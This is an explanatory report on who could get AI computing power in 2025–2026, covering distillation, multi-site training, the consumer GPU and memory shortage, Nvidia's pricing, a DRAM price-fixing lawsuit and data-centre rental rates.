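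Models this close to the frontier don't normally fit on a gaming card, but people are finding ways to run them with very few GPUs. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes running a 748-billion-parameter model whose weights take up 510 GB. The company kept most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and got almost 79 tokens a second. Reading all 510 GB for every token at that speed would require memory more than ten times as fast as an H100's, so the model must use only a small part of its weights for each token. DeepSeek usually builds mixture-of-experts models, a design that saves compute in training and also makes this setup possible.

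This was a company's demonstration of its own software, with one user and the model's reasoning switched off. The machine also had a server processor and used 468 GiB of ordinary memory, about 20 times what the graphics card holds. Its owner needs only one GPU but a lot of ordinary memory instead, and the same three firms dominate the market for that memory too.

### Learning from a stronger model

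Distillation means training a smaller or weaker model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to many questions, and often its working too. The model being trained doesn't have to discover a good method by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute.

DeepSeek's own models show how well this can work. Alibaba's chat version of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, according to figures Epoch AI collected. After DeepSeek trained the same underlying model on answers from R1, it scored 62%, slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-mini had scored four months earlier. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 550 hours on a single H100. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1,100, not counting the cost of training Qwen and R1 in the first place.

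In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official as saying Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

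The second account is more plausible. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design would have cut its training compute even without answers from American models. But distillation probably explains part of why the Chinese models in the table above did so well with so little compute. Export controls on chips can't stop distillation, because a developer needs only an account with the stronger model's provider. The provider can try to block it by closing suspicious accounts. Distillation can't easily put the student model ahead, because it requires a stronger model to copy, but it shortens the wait for a capability that someone else has already built.

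### Training across many sites

A developer without a large cluster could try to combine smaller groups of chips in different places, but the groups would have to exchange a lot of data. For a 10-billion-parameter model, one full set of updates at 16 bits takes up 20 GB. Meta's 400-gigabit links could move that in under half a second, but a 1-gigabit internet connection would take 160 seconds. If each training step lasts a few seconds, chips on the slower connection would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

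Developers training one model across several sites usually let each site train its own copy for perhaps a hundred steps and then average the results. The start-up Prime Intellect used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens with computers on three continents. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/600 of the computation used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Training a leading model this way would take far more computation than INTELLECT-1 did.

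Much larger training runs have also used several sites, but the companies behind them already had plenty of chips. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres connected by its own network. The advantage for such a company is that it doesn't need to find enough electricity in one place.

Spreading a training run across many locations also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Suppose volunteers offered their RTX 4090s, and each card managed 10^14 operations a second despite the slow connections, which is generous. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take nearly 3,200 years of card time, so 10,000 cards would have to run for about four months. A government might fail to notice such a network, since there would be no large building to photograph. But organising it would be hard, and the resulting model would by then be well behind the best ones.

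### Reaching the frontier first

Most improvements in efficiency help the companies with the most chips at least as much as anyone else. If a published method makes training eight times as efficient, a developer that can use 10^25 FLOP and one that can use 10^27 both get eight times as much effective compute, so the larger one is still 100 times ahead. Leading companies also keep some of their methods secret, and only they benefit from those. Distillation is an exception because it mainly helps developers that are behind.

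Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", and the leading companies' spending suggests they agree. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Part of that spending goes to serving customers, but companies probably wouldn't keep buying so many chips if better methods could replace them.

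More compute doesn't guarantee the best model, since GPT-5 is ahead of Grok 4 despite using less. The lead that more compute gives also seems fairly short. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind, partly because of rented and smuggled chips and distillation.

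How much a gap of three or four months matters depends on the purpose. Epoch AI equates the average gap of early 2026 with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which a business choosing a supplier would notice. A few months' warning could give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers can freely download a model that finds them. A regulator hoping to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently would gain very little from controlling the chips that the first developer used.

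### Running a model at scale

Falling prices haven't made it cheap to use the latest models for long tasks. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because the newest models use more compute per question. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the average length of an answer was growing 5-fold a year for reasoning models and 2.2-fold for others. Users content with last year's performance can still get it for much less.

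The single-card machine that Axel Labs demonstrated generates 79 tokens a second, so a 20,000-token answer takes a little over four minutes and the machine can produce about 340 of them a day. That is plenty for one person, but a service that gave a billion users one such answer a day would need about three million of these machines. Data centres are more efficient because they process many users' requests together and so read the weights from memory less often, but they still need a great many accelerators.

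AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, add to the demand. The world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Its measure of agent capacity includes memory and connections between chips as well as calculating speed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if all of them ran on cheap models. However efficient models become, the number of agents someone can run at once depends on how many chips they own or can rent.

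This gives a regulator some influence after a model's weights are public. A criminal group could download the weights, but to run 100,000 copies it would need a large data centre or a cloud account, and either is easier to notice than a gaming PC. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. Ansari rated none adequate against a government that runs its own data centres, and the ratings don't cover people who use their own hardware.

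Some harmful uses also need very little computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who can afford a gaming PC can afford one such attack, and a shortage of accelerators would matter only to an attacker who wanted thousands of attacks.

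## The second graphics card shortage, 2025 and 2026

Running AI at home usually takes a gaming graphics card with plenty of memory. These cards were hard to find in early 2025, and in 2026 they became scarce again and much more expensive. The main cause of the second shortage was demand for memory from the companies building large AI systems, though the first shortage had hardly affected those companies.

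### The RTX 50 launch

Nvidia put the RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 on sale on 30 January 2025. The RTX 5090 had 32 GB of memory and a list price of $1,999, and the RTX 5080 had 16 GB and a list price of $999. Nvidia had warned that they might sell out, and at the big American retailers they did so within minutes. Overclockers UK, a British shop, had expected fewer than ten RTX 5090s and a few hundred RTX 5080s for launch day. PowerGPU, an American company that builds PCs to order, said it had been told to expect poor availability for three months. Resellers were soon selling the RTX 5090 for around twice its list price.

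The launch was much like that of the RTX 30 in 2020, but Nvidia was better prepared for resellers. In February it began inviting selected customers to buy its own-brand cards. It considered only people who had opened an Nvidia account by launch day, so scalpers couldn't improve their chances by registering hundreds of new accounts.

Supply improved during the year, and by autumn most cards below the RTX 5090 sold for about list price. Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was $3.7 billion, 47% more than a year earlier. In NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress credited strong demand and better supply. But by then a memory shortage was pushing up the cost of making the next cards.

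### How AI took the memory

Graphics card memory (GDDR), ordinary PC memory and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI accelerators are all types of DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a computer is using it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply of all three. They cut production during a slump in 2022 and 2023, then moved factory capacity to HBM when AI companies began ordering huge amounts of it.

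HBM also uses about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, by Micron's estimate. If a factory moves 30 of every 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it makes 30% less ordinary memory, and those 30 wafers yield only as many gigabytes of HBM as 10 wafers would yield of ordinary memory. The factory's total output in gigabytes falls by 20%, even though it is running at full capacity.

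DRAM prices reportedly rose 172% during 2025. In early 2026 the PC maker HP told investors that memory had risen from 15–18% to 35% of the cost of a PC's materials in one quarter. Shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, limited how much memory each customer could buy.

Big buyers had less trouble. Reuters reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had told memory makers they would take as much as they could get at any price. Smaller electronics companies had to pay sooner or in advance. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centres. Reports said Stargate could use up to 40% of the world's DRAM output. That figure reflects OpenAI's ambitions rather than its actual use, because a letter of intent isn't a purchase.

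Nvidia warned investors in February 2026 that limited supply would hold back its gaming business "in Q1 and beyond" despite strong demand. When an analyst asked whether gaming revenue could still grow that year, chief financial officer Colette Kress said supply would be "very tight" for a couple of quarters, TechSpot reported. In August she was more explicit about the cause, saying in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that memory scarcity was "driven in large part by the AI buildout itself". Nvidia expected supply to limit its overall growth until at least January 2028.

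Nvidia pays the higher memory prices too. It expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 75% to a low of 71% or 72%. A company with margins that high can outbid almost anyone else for memory, which a board maker selling $250 graphics cards can't do.

### The missing Super cards and the squeeze on cheap ones

Nvidia had released improved "Super" versions of some cards partway through several earlier generations, including the RTX 40 series. Leaks in 2025 described RTX 50 Super cards with more memory, including an RTX 5080 Super with 24 GB instead of 16. Such a card would have been attractive for running AI models at home. Nvidia never announced it or officially cancelled it. TechSpot concluded from Kress's warning that the Super cards would not appear soon and probably never would. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that analysts also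 thought Nvidia might release no new gaming GPU in 2026. Both were inferences, though reasonable ones, and in October 2026 a 24 GB RTX 5080 was still only a rumour.

The best evidence that supply fell comes from PC Partner, which owns the Zotac, Inno3D and Manli brands. It told investors in August 2026 that shortages had reduced the number of graphics cards it sold in the first half of the year. Its average price per card rose 10.7%, but its revenue grew only 1.5%, to about $820 million, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026). If all of that revenue came from graphics cards, it sold about 8% fewer of them. PC Partner also sells other products, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

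PC Partner's net profit more than doubled, from $31.9 million to $69.5 million. Revenue grew by only about $12 million, so most of the extra profit must have come from lower costs or better margins. The company may have been selling cards with memory it had bought before the worst of the price rises. At least one board maker seems to have kept some of the profit from this shortage, whereas in 2020 much of the profit from scarcity went to people reselling cards on eBay.

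PC Partner expected the shortage to become "even more" severe for entry-level cards in the second half of 2026. Cheap cards are vulnerable because memory makes up a larger share of their price. If graphics memory rose by $7 a gigabyte, an 8 GB card that sold for $249 would cost $56 more to make, or 22% of its price. A 32 GB RTX 5090 would cost $224 more to make, but that is only 11% of its list price. Board makers with limited memory will also probably prefer to put it in cards with a larger profit.

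PC Partner was also waiting significantly longer for processors and other parts besides memory, and James (2026) reported in *There's a looming GPU supply crisis* that the company expected heavy constraints on the supply of GPUs. AMD confirmed that it would raise its prices again. Bendle (2026) noted in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* that shops had also stopped offering the discounts that usually make a generation cheaper as it ages.

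### The disappearing RTX 5090

In October 2026 rumours spread that Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 5090. The supposed reason, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, was that Nvidia wanted to keep the card's processor, the GB202, for AI workstations. The American chain Micro Center began listing the card as "Not Carried", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center*. The card was also missing from Nvidia's own store.

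Nvidia denied that it had discontinued the RTX 5090. Jeff Fisher, who runs its GeForce business, said at an event in Taipei that Nvidia was still making and shipping the card but that supply was "somewhat constrained". *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) quotes him from a translation of a Taiwanese report, so the exact wording is uncertain.

The denial doesn't rule out the rest of the rumour. Nvidia could keep shipping a small number of RTX 5090s while putting most GB202 chips into workstation cards, and Fisher would still be right that the card was not discontinued. But nobody has published figures showing that Nvidia diverted chips in this way. The short supply is confirmed, as is the lack of stock at some shops. The production halt and the diversion remain rumours from the supply chain.

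Later in October the laptop maker XMG said it was raising the price of its RTX 5090 models because of "substantial price increases for upcoming GPU shipments", TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 stock is looking shakier by the day* reported. XMG buys these chips, so its statement is better evidence than an anonymous tip, though it concerns the laptop version. By 30 October the RTX 5080 had also disappeared from Nvidia's store. Nvidia again said the card was still available but in limited supply, according to CriticalPixel's *RTX 5080 Vanishes From Nvidia's Store as Prices Hit $2,000* (2026), which relayed a report by the games site IGN.

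The table compares October's prices with the typical eBay prices that Driscoll recorded in the first shortage. The RTX 5090 price of $8,500 comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*.

| Card | Memory | List price | Price in the shortage | Multiple of list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 10 GB | $699 | $1,300 (eBay, to January 2021) | 1.9 |
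| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $1,499 | $2,159 (eBay, to January 2021) | 1.4 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $2,000 (retail, late October 2026) | 2.0 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $8,500 (Amazon, mid-October 2026) | 4.3 |

The older prices are medians of completed sales, whereas $8,500 is a seller's asking price from a time when buyers feared the card would soon be unavailable. Some people may have paid much less.

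Even so, in 2026 the card with more memory has by far the larger markup. In 2020 and early 2021 it had the smaller one, because mining depended on the speed of a card's memory and gained little from extra capacity. The cost of memory can't explain the 2026 difference, since the RTX 5090 has only twice as much memory as the RTX 5080, but its price rose by about $6,500, compared with $1,000 for the RTX 5080. The most likely reason is that people want the RTX 5090 for AI, where 32 GB on one card allows a much larger model than 16 GB does. A bigger cut in the RTX 5090's supply would have a similar effect, and both may be true.

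### Why this shortage is different

In 2020 and 2021 gamers and miners wanted the same finished cards, so shops could at least use a lottery or a queue to give gamers a fair chance. In 2026 the largest competing buyers want memory rather than gaming cards, and they buy it before it can be made into cards, so no retail rule can help gamers compete with them.

The two industries also share more of their suppliers than they used to. Samsung made the processors for the RTX 30 cards, but TSMC makes them for both the RTX 50 cards and Nvidia's current accelerators. The industries compete even more directly for graphics memory. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card popular for AI, carries 96 GB of the same type as the RTX 5090, enough for three RTX 5090s or six RTX 5080s.

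The first shortage ended quickly because mining income collapsed and then Ethereum stopped needing graphics cards. No similar change is scheduled for AI. If spending on AI did collapse, memory makers could move capacity back to ordinary products, but home users would gain less from second-hand equipment than they did in 2022, when they could put used mining cards in gaming PCs. Used AI accelerators often come as part of large servers that need special power and cooling.

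Higher memory prices affect people who want to run AI independently whether they buy a graphics card with a lot of memory or the alternative, a PC with a lot of ordinary memory. Axel Labs' single-card machine, for example, used 468 GiB of ordinary memory. If that much memory cost $2,000 at the start of 2025, a 172% rise would have brought it to about $5,400 by the end of the year, and prices kept rising in 2026.

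The shortage limits what people can do less than one would expect from the prices. Anyone who already owns a suitable card can keep using it, and small models keep improving. The shortage mainly hurts newcomers and people who need a bigger card than the one they have. Hosted AI services are still easy to access, but their users depend on a company that can change the model, record what they ask or close their accounts.

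### Is Nvidia pushing people to the cloud?

Some critics think Nvidia is deliberately withholding high-memory cards so that people will have to rent computing power. They point first to what it charges for memory. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same GB202 processor as the RTX 5090 and has three times the memory. Shops charged roughly $8,500 for it in 2025, about $6,500 more than the RTX 5090's list price. Even at $10 a gigabyte, which would have been expensive before the shortage, the extra 64 GB would account for only $640 of the difference. The RTX PRO 6000 also has slightly more of the processor enabled and comes with professional software support, but much of the remaining difference is presumably profit.

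This is good evidence that Nvidia charges AI users extra for memory. It also kept its top gaming cards at 24 GB from the RTX 3090 in 2020 until the RTX 5090 in 2025, long before memory was scarce. But someone who buys an RTX PRO 6000 can run models without a cloud service, so charging a high price for it would be an odd way to push customers to the cloud. Nvidia has also been adding products for running models locally. In October 2025 it began selling the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, for $3,999. Its memory is much slower than an RTX 5090's, so it generates text more slowly, but it can hold far larger models. Nvidia then launched a 72 GB workstation card for AI developers. Its revenue from professional graphics was $1.3 billion in the quarter to January 2026, up 159% from a year earlier.

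The second argument is that Nvidia profits from the cloud. Nvidia runs GeForce Now, which streams games from remote servers for a monthly fee. It doesn't compete with Amazon as a general cloud provider, and in that sense Kress was right to tell investors in August 2026, "We don't own a cloud ourselves." But Nvidia has also begun to take a share of revenue from some smaller AI clouds. It promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does, which helps the owner borrow money, and in return it gets a share of the rent above a set level. Kress said Nvidia would "get paid twice" this way, once for the hardware and again from the rent.

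Nvidia therefore has a reason to like renting, but it is a weak reason to keep gaming cards scarce. Kress expected the arrangement to bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term, whereas Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in one quarter. Nearly all of that revenue comes from selling hardware, and the customers buying it already want more than Nvidia can supply.

A simpler explanation is that Nvidia puts scarce parts where they earn the most. At 2025 prices, each gigabyte of graphics memory brought in about $89 in an RTX PRO 6000 and $62 in an RTX 5090. If processors are the scarcer part, the difference is much greater, because both cards use a GB202 processor, and the RTX PRO 6000 sold for $8,500 and the RTX 5090 for $1,999. These are shop prices, and Nvidia receives only part of them, but its margins also support this explanation. Gaming had a gross margin of 58.46%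 in mid-2026, according to S&P Global (2026), compared with 75% for the whole company.

This explanation also fits the memory shortages at laptop and phone makers, which gain nothing when someone rents an Nvidia GPU. The claim that Nvidia is pushing users to the cloud would be more convincing if Nvidia cut back its high-memory workstation cards and desktop computers even after memory became plentiful again. So far, it has expanded both product lines.

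Scarcity can push people from buying GPUs to renting them in the cloud, whether or not anyone planned it. Suppose a suitable GPU rents for $2 an hour and a person uses it for three hours a day. Leaving out electricity and the rest of the PC, an RTX 5090 bought at list price pays for itself in 11 months. At $8,500 it takes almost four years, and a better card will probably be available by then.

### The lawsuit against the memory makers

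On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging that the companies deliberately caused part of the memory shortage by agreeing to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought such memory indirectly, for instance inside a PC. According to the complaint, prices rose 697% over 18 months, to about eight times their earlier level. If most of those 18 months fell after the start of 2025, prices must have nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, after rising 172% in 2025. That is possible, since HP's memory costs more than doubled in one quarter, but the 697% and 172% figures may also cover different products.

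American law forbids competitors to agree on cutting supply, but it lets them watch one another and make the same decision separately, which is easy with only three large companies. The buyers have no direct evidence of an agreement, so they have to point to behaviour that would make little sense without one. The memory makers called the case a "repackaged version" of an earlier suit that an appeals court had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.

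On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss it. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reports that she agreed with the companies on one central point. The move to HBM was not suspicious by itself, because even the complaint accepted that HBM was more profitable. She was more troubled by what the buyers say came with it:

- Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused long-term contracts to major buyers of ordinary memory, although all three companies had signed such contracts for HBM.
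- Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand, while prices were at record levels.
- Samsung and Micron delayed or stopped work on new DRAM factories.
- All three decided within the same quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4, an older type of PC memory that was still in wide use.
- In January 2026 all three began asking customers nearly identical questions before selling to them.

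Some of this has an innocent explanation. A company that can sell all its memory to data centres has little reason to keep a consumer brand. Memory makers had also just been through a slump, so each could have been wary of building factories that would open after the boom. Sellers in a shortage often check whether customers are hoarding, much as Nvidia checked whether data centres were ready for its H100s. It is harder to explain why three competitors would settle on almost the same questions in the same month. Wise thought this strongly supported an inference of conspiracy and noted that the AI boom, the companies' stated reason, had begun years earlier.

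At this stage a judge has to assume that the buyers' allegations are true, so the ruling means only that the case can continue. The companies had until 7 December 2026 to file their answers, and the first conference to plan the case is due on 12 January 2027. If the buyers prove an agreement, it will mean that the memory makers made the shortage worse to raise prices, but not that they were trying to decide who could use AI. A new memory factory takes years to build, so even a quick victory in court would do little for anyone looking for a graphics card in 2027.

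## Who gets data-centre computing power in 2026

In 2026, AI companies outbid gamers for memory and also competed with one another for accelerators. By late October, hourly rents had reportedly risen that year by between about 35% (for the H100) and 160% (for the H200), although neither chip was new. For most of the year, customers had to sign a long contract and pay much of it in advance to get access. Some rents began to fall in November.

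### Rents by chip

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The 70-billion-parameter training run from the earlier example takes about 4.4 million H100-hours, so its rental cost would have risen from $7.5 million to $10.3 million.

Rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose much faster. The investor Tunguz tracked the Blackwell B200 on an index from the company Ornn and also gave its premium over the H200, from which the H200's price can be calculated. Of the later figures in the table, the H100's comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the H200's from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the other two from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

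| Chip | March 2026 | Late April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.35 | No figure | $2.74 (16 October) |
| H200 | About $2.03 | About $3.15 | $6.53 (late November) |
| B200 | $2.31 | $4.95 | $9.52 (28 November) |
| B300 | No figure | No figure | $10.85 (28 November) |

A product based on Ornn's H100 index reached a record $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). But rental prices for the H200 and B200 kept rising into the autumn.

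### Why the indices disagree

The table's March prices for the H100 and H200 come from different kinds of deals, which is why the H200 appears about 30 cents cheaper despite having the same processor and more memory. SemiAnalysis asks cloud companies and their customers what they pay for a one-year contract, and checks the answers against transactions, including some it arranges itself. Ornn uses prices negotiated between data centres and buyers, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*, and Tunguz treats Ornn's B200 figure as a spot price. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite that combines prices from clouds, marketplaces and its own surveys (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

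In mid-October the median advertised price for renting an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% more than the $2.74 customers were paying in completed rentals. The lower figure covers neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, and gives more weight to big rentals, whose customers can bargain. The higher figure comes from 36 price listings for customers who make no commitment. A listing can also stay up when the provider has nothing left to rent.

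*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) suggests that older chips have hardly become more expensive. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median posted price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips but only from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023. The second group includes the H100 and H200 but also the older A100 and cheaper cards, so a steep rise for the H200 could leave the group's median almost unchanged. The providers in the sample also change over time.

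TrendForce reported that Chinese sources thought SemiAnalysis's figure of a 40% rise in H100 rents was exaggerated. But the typical rents those sources gave rose from 50,000–60,000 yuan to 80,000–90,000, or about 55% between the midpoints. The later figure includes the cost of the rack, though, and the earlier one may not.

For someone planning a project, the completed-rental indices are probably the best guide to what it costs to rent a chip today. The one-year contract price is more useful for judging whether a small laboratory can afford to reserve chips in advance.

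### Why old chips became dearer

In 2026, large AI laboratories and cloud companies could borrow easily, and they tied up nearly all new accelerator capacity in contracts of up to five years, SemiAnalysis found, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Everyone else had to bid for older chips, which normally lose value as newer ones do the same work for less.

Rising memory prices also made replacement servers more expensive. In early 2026, contract prices for ordinary server memory were heading for about five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis estimates reported by Longport. Companies that already owned H200 servers had bought the memory before the rise and could charge rents closer to the cost of a new machine. TrendForce describes one H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 that was worth 3 million after more than a year of use.

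Memory probably explains why the H200's rent rose so much more than the H100's. An H200 has 141 GB, an H100 has 80 GB and a B200 has about 190 GB. At the autumn prices in the table, each gigabyte rented for 3.4 cents an hour on an H100, 4.6 cents on an H200 and 5 cents on a B200. Rent per unit of arithmetic varied far more, since the H200 rented for 2.4 times as much as the H100 but has the same processor. Renters seem to have been paying largely for the memory to run big models and long conversations. The comparison is rough because the prices are from slightly different dates.

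Demand was strong enough to support these rents. If an AI tool earns its user five to ten times what it costs, as SemiAnalysis supposes, the user will accept a large price increase. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before or during a jump in B200 prices. This is only a correlation, and with so many releases, some would have coincided with a jump by chance.

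SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC barely raised their prices. Most of the difference between a chip's cost and the revenue it could bring in went to whoever already had one. Scalpers made the same kind of profit on the RTX 3080 graphics card in 2020, but this time the sellers were cloud companies with signed contracts.

### The price of a short commitment

The hourly rent also depends heavily on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by the rent for a megawatt of capacity. The last column converts this to a rough hourly price per chip, assuming that a megawatt runs about 500 Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale are neoclouds.

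| Contract | Length | Rent per megawatt per year | Rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | $9.10 |
| SpaceX to Anthropic and Google, estimated by the bank HSBC | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million | $5.00–11.40 |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.60 |
| IREN to Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.20 |
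| Nscale's average | About 5 years | $13.45 million | $3.10 |
| IREN to Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | $2.20 |

The contracts also differ in ways other than length. Microsoft signed with IREN in November 2025, before most of the rise in rents, and the Nvidia contract counts only the power that reaches the computers. But these differences can't explain the whole gap.

The lowest hourly rate requires the largest total commitment. At Microsoft's rate, one megawatt costs $48.5 million over five years. Six months at CoreWeave's short-term rate costs $20 million, less than half as much in total, but four times as much per hour. A start-up that may not exist in five years has to take a short-term deal, if it can find one.

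By mid-2026 even one-year contracts were hard to find. SemiAnalysis (2026) knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered them, and some of those wanted full payment in advance. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a megawatt of capacity costs about $50 million to build and can earn $40 million a year. On those figures, a customer who paid for a year in advance would pay the cloud company four-fifths of the cost of the hardware and building without owning any of it.

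### Renting from rivals and borrowing from suppliers

Anthropic needed so much computing power that it asked two competitors for help. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, approached Meta, which declined, according to 量子位's *硅谷AI现状*. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's Grok models, agreed in May to provide more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Google also rents from SpaceX, although it designs its own AI chips. In August, SpaceX reported quarterly AI revenue of $2.56 billion, up 247% from a year earlier.

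These arrangements make commercial sense for both sides. SpaceX could earn more from its chips by serving a competitor's customers than its own, and Anthropic could serve more users immediately. The Information counts $517 billion in deals that Anthropic made elsewhere in 11 months. A company that can sign contracts this large can finance data centres that would not otherwise exist, so its purchases take capacity from others mainly in the short run, while the supply of chips is fixed.

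Chip suppliers now help finance computing capacity. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips. Nvidia also guarantees some neoclouds' income and rents capacity back from IREN. SemiAnalysis thought that by mid-2026 financing was becoming one of the main obstacles to expansion, as buildings had been in 2025 and chips in early 2026. If so, an income guarantee from Nvidia may matter as much to a neocloud as its place in the queue for chips.

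The guarantees can help smaller customers. Nvidia's AICP programme is bringing more than 600 megawatts online through Firmus, Sharon AI, GMI and other partners, mostly for contracts of one to three years. But Nvidia chooses the partners, so neoclouds have a reason to stay on good terms with it and perhaps to avoid buying AMD chips.

### Rationing inside the laboratories

Working for a big company didn't guarantee a researcher enough chips. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models. Less than two years later, Shazeer told a team that Google had cut its computing power in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes stepped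 in to move chips to projects he thought important, 量子位 reported.

Price plays little part in this kind of allocation. A manager decides which idea deserves the chips, and a researcher who disagrees can argue, wait or resign. One person's departure shows that compute had become something an employer needed to offer alongside pay, though it doesn't prove that the manager was wrong.

Laboratories also have to divide chips between research and customers. Musk said in late 2026 that SpaceX, which was renting some of its own chips to competitors, wanted to rent capacity from others to run Grok. It could then use all the chips it hadn't rented out at Colossus 2, its largest data centre, for training. SpaceX wanted only Blackwell systems with good software support and physical security, and they had to be running already because chips promised for next year would not help Grok's current users.

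Users experience the rationing as limits on how much they can use AI models. When Anthropic announced its SpaceX deal, it raised the limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and for developers who use its models in their own software. Until then, those customers could not buy as much as they wanted at the posted price, which is a shortage even though they were not buying chips.

### Start-ups and resellers

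Small companies used to rent GPUs from Amazon and other clouds by the hour. In 2026 some providers told them to commit for several years, pay up to 30% of the contract in advance and find another company to guarantee the payments, 量子位 reported. A 30% deposit on 512 H100s rented for three years at $2.35 an hour each would be $9.5 million. Start-ups risk wasting their investors' money if they rent more than their customers need, or turning customers away if they rent too little.

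Investors helped start-ups get computing power, as they had in 2023. The start-up programme Y Combinator set up a GPU cluster for its companies in July, and the venture capital firm Radical Ventures helped its companies negotiate with suppliers. San Francisco Compute was now searching for unused servers around the world, and found some in old chicken sheds in rural America. Its chief executive, Evan Conrad, called it "a big gold rush". The company's customers included Nvidia as well as small start-ups.

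The shortage was especially hard on start-ups that lease GPUs, run open-weight models on them and sell the output. They were finding it harder to get enough capacity for their customers, and some had begun to buy chips instead, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Buying protects them from rising rents and from losing leased chips when the owner wants them back, but it also means borrowing a lot of money for equipment that may soon lose value.

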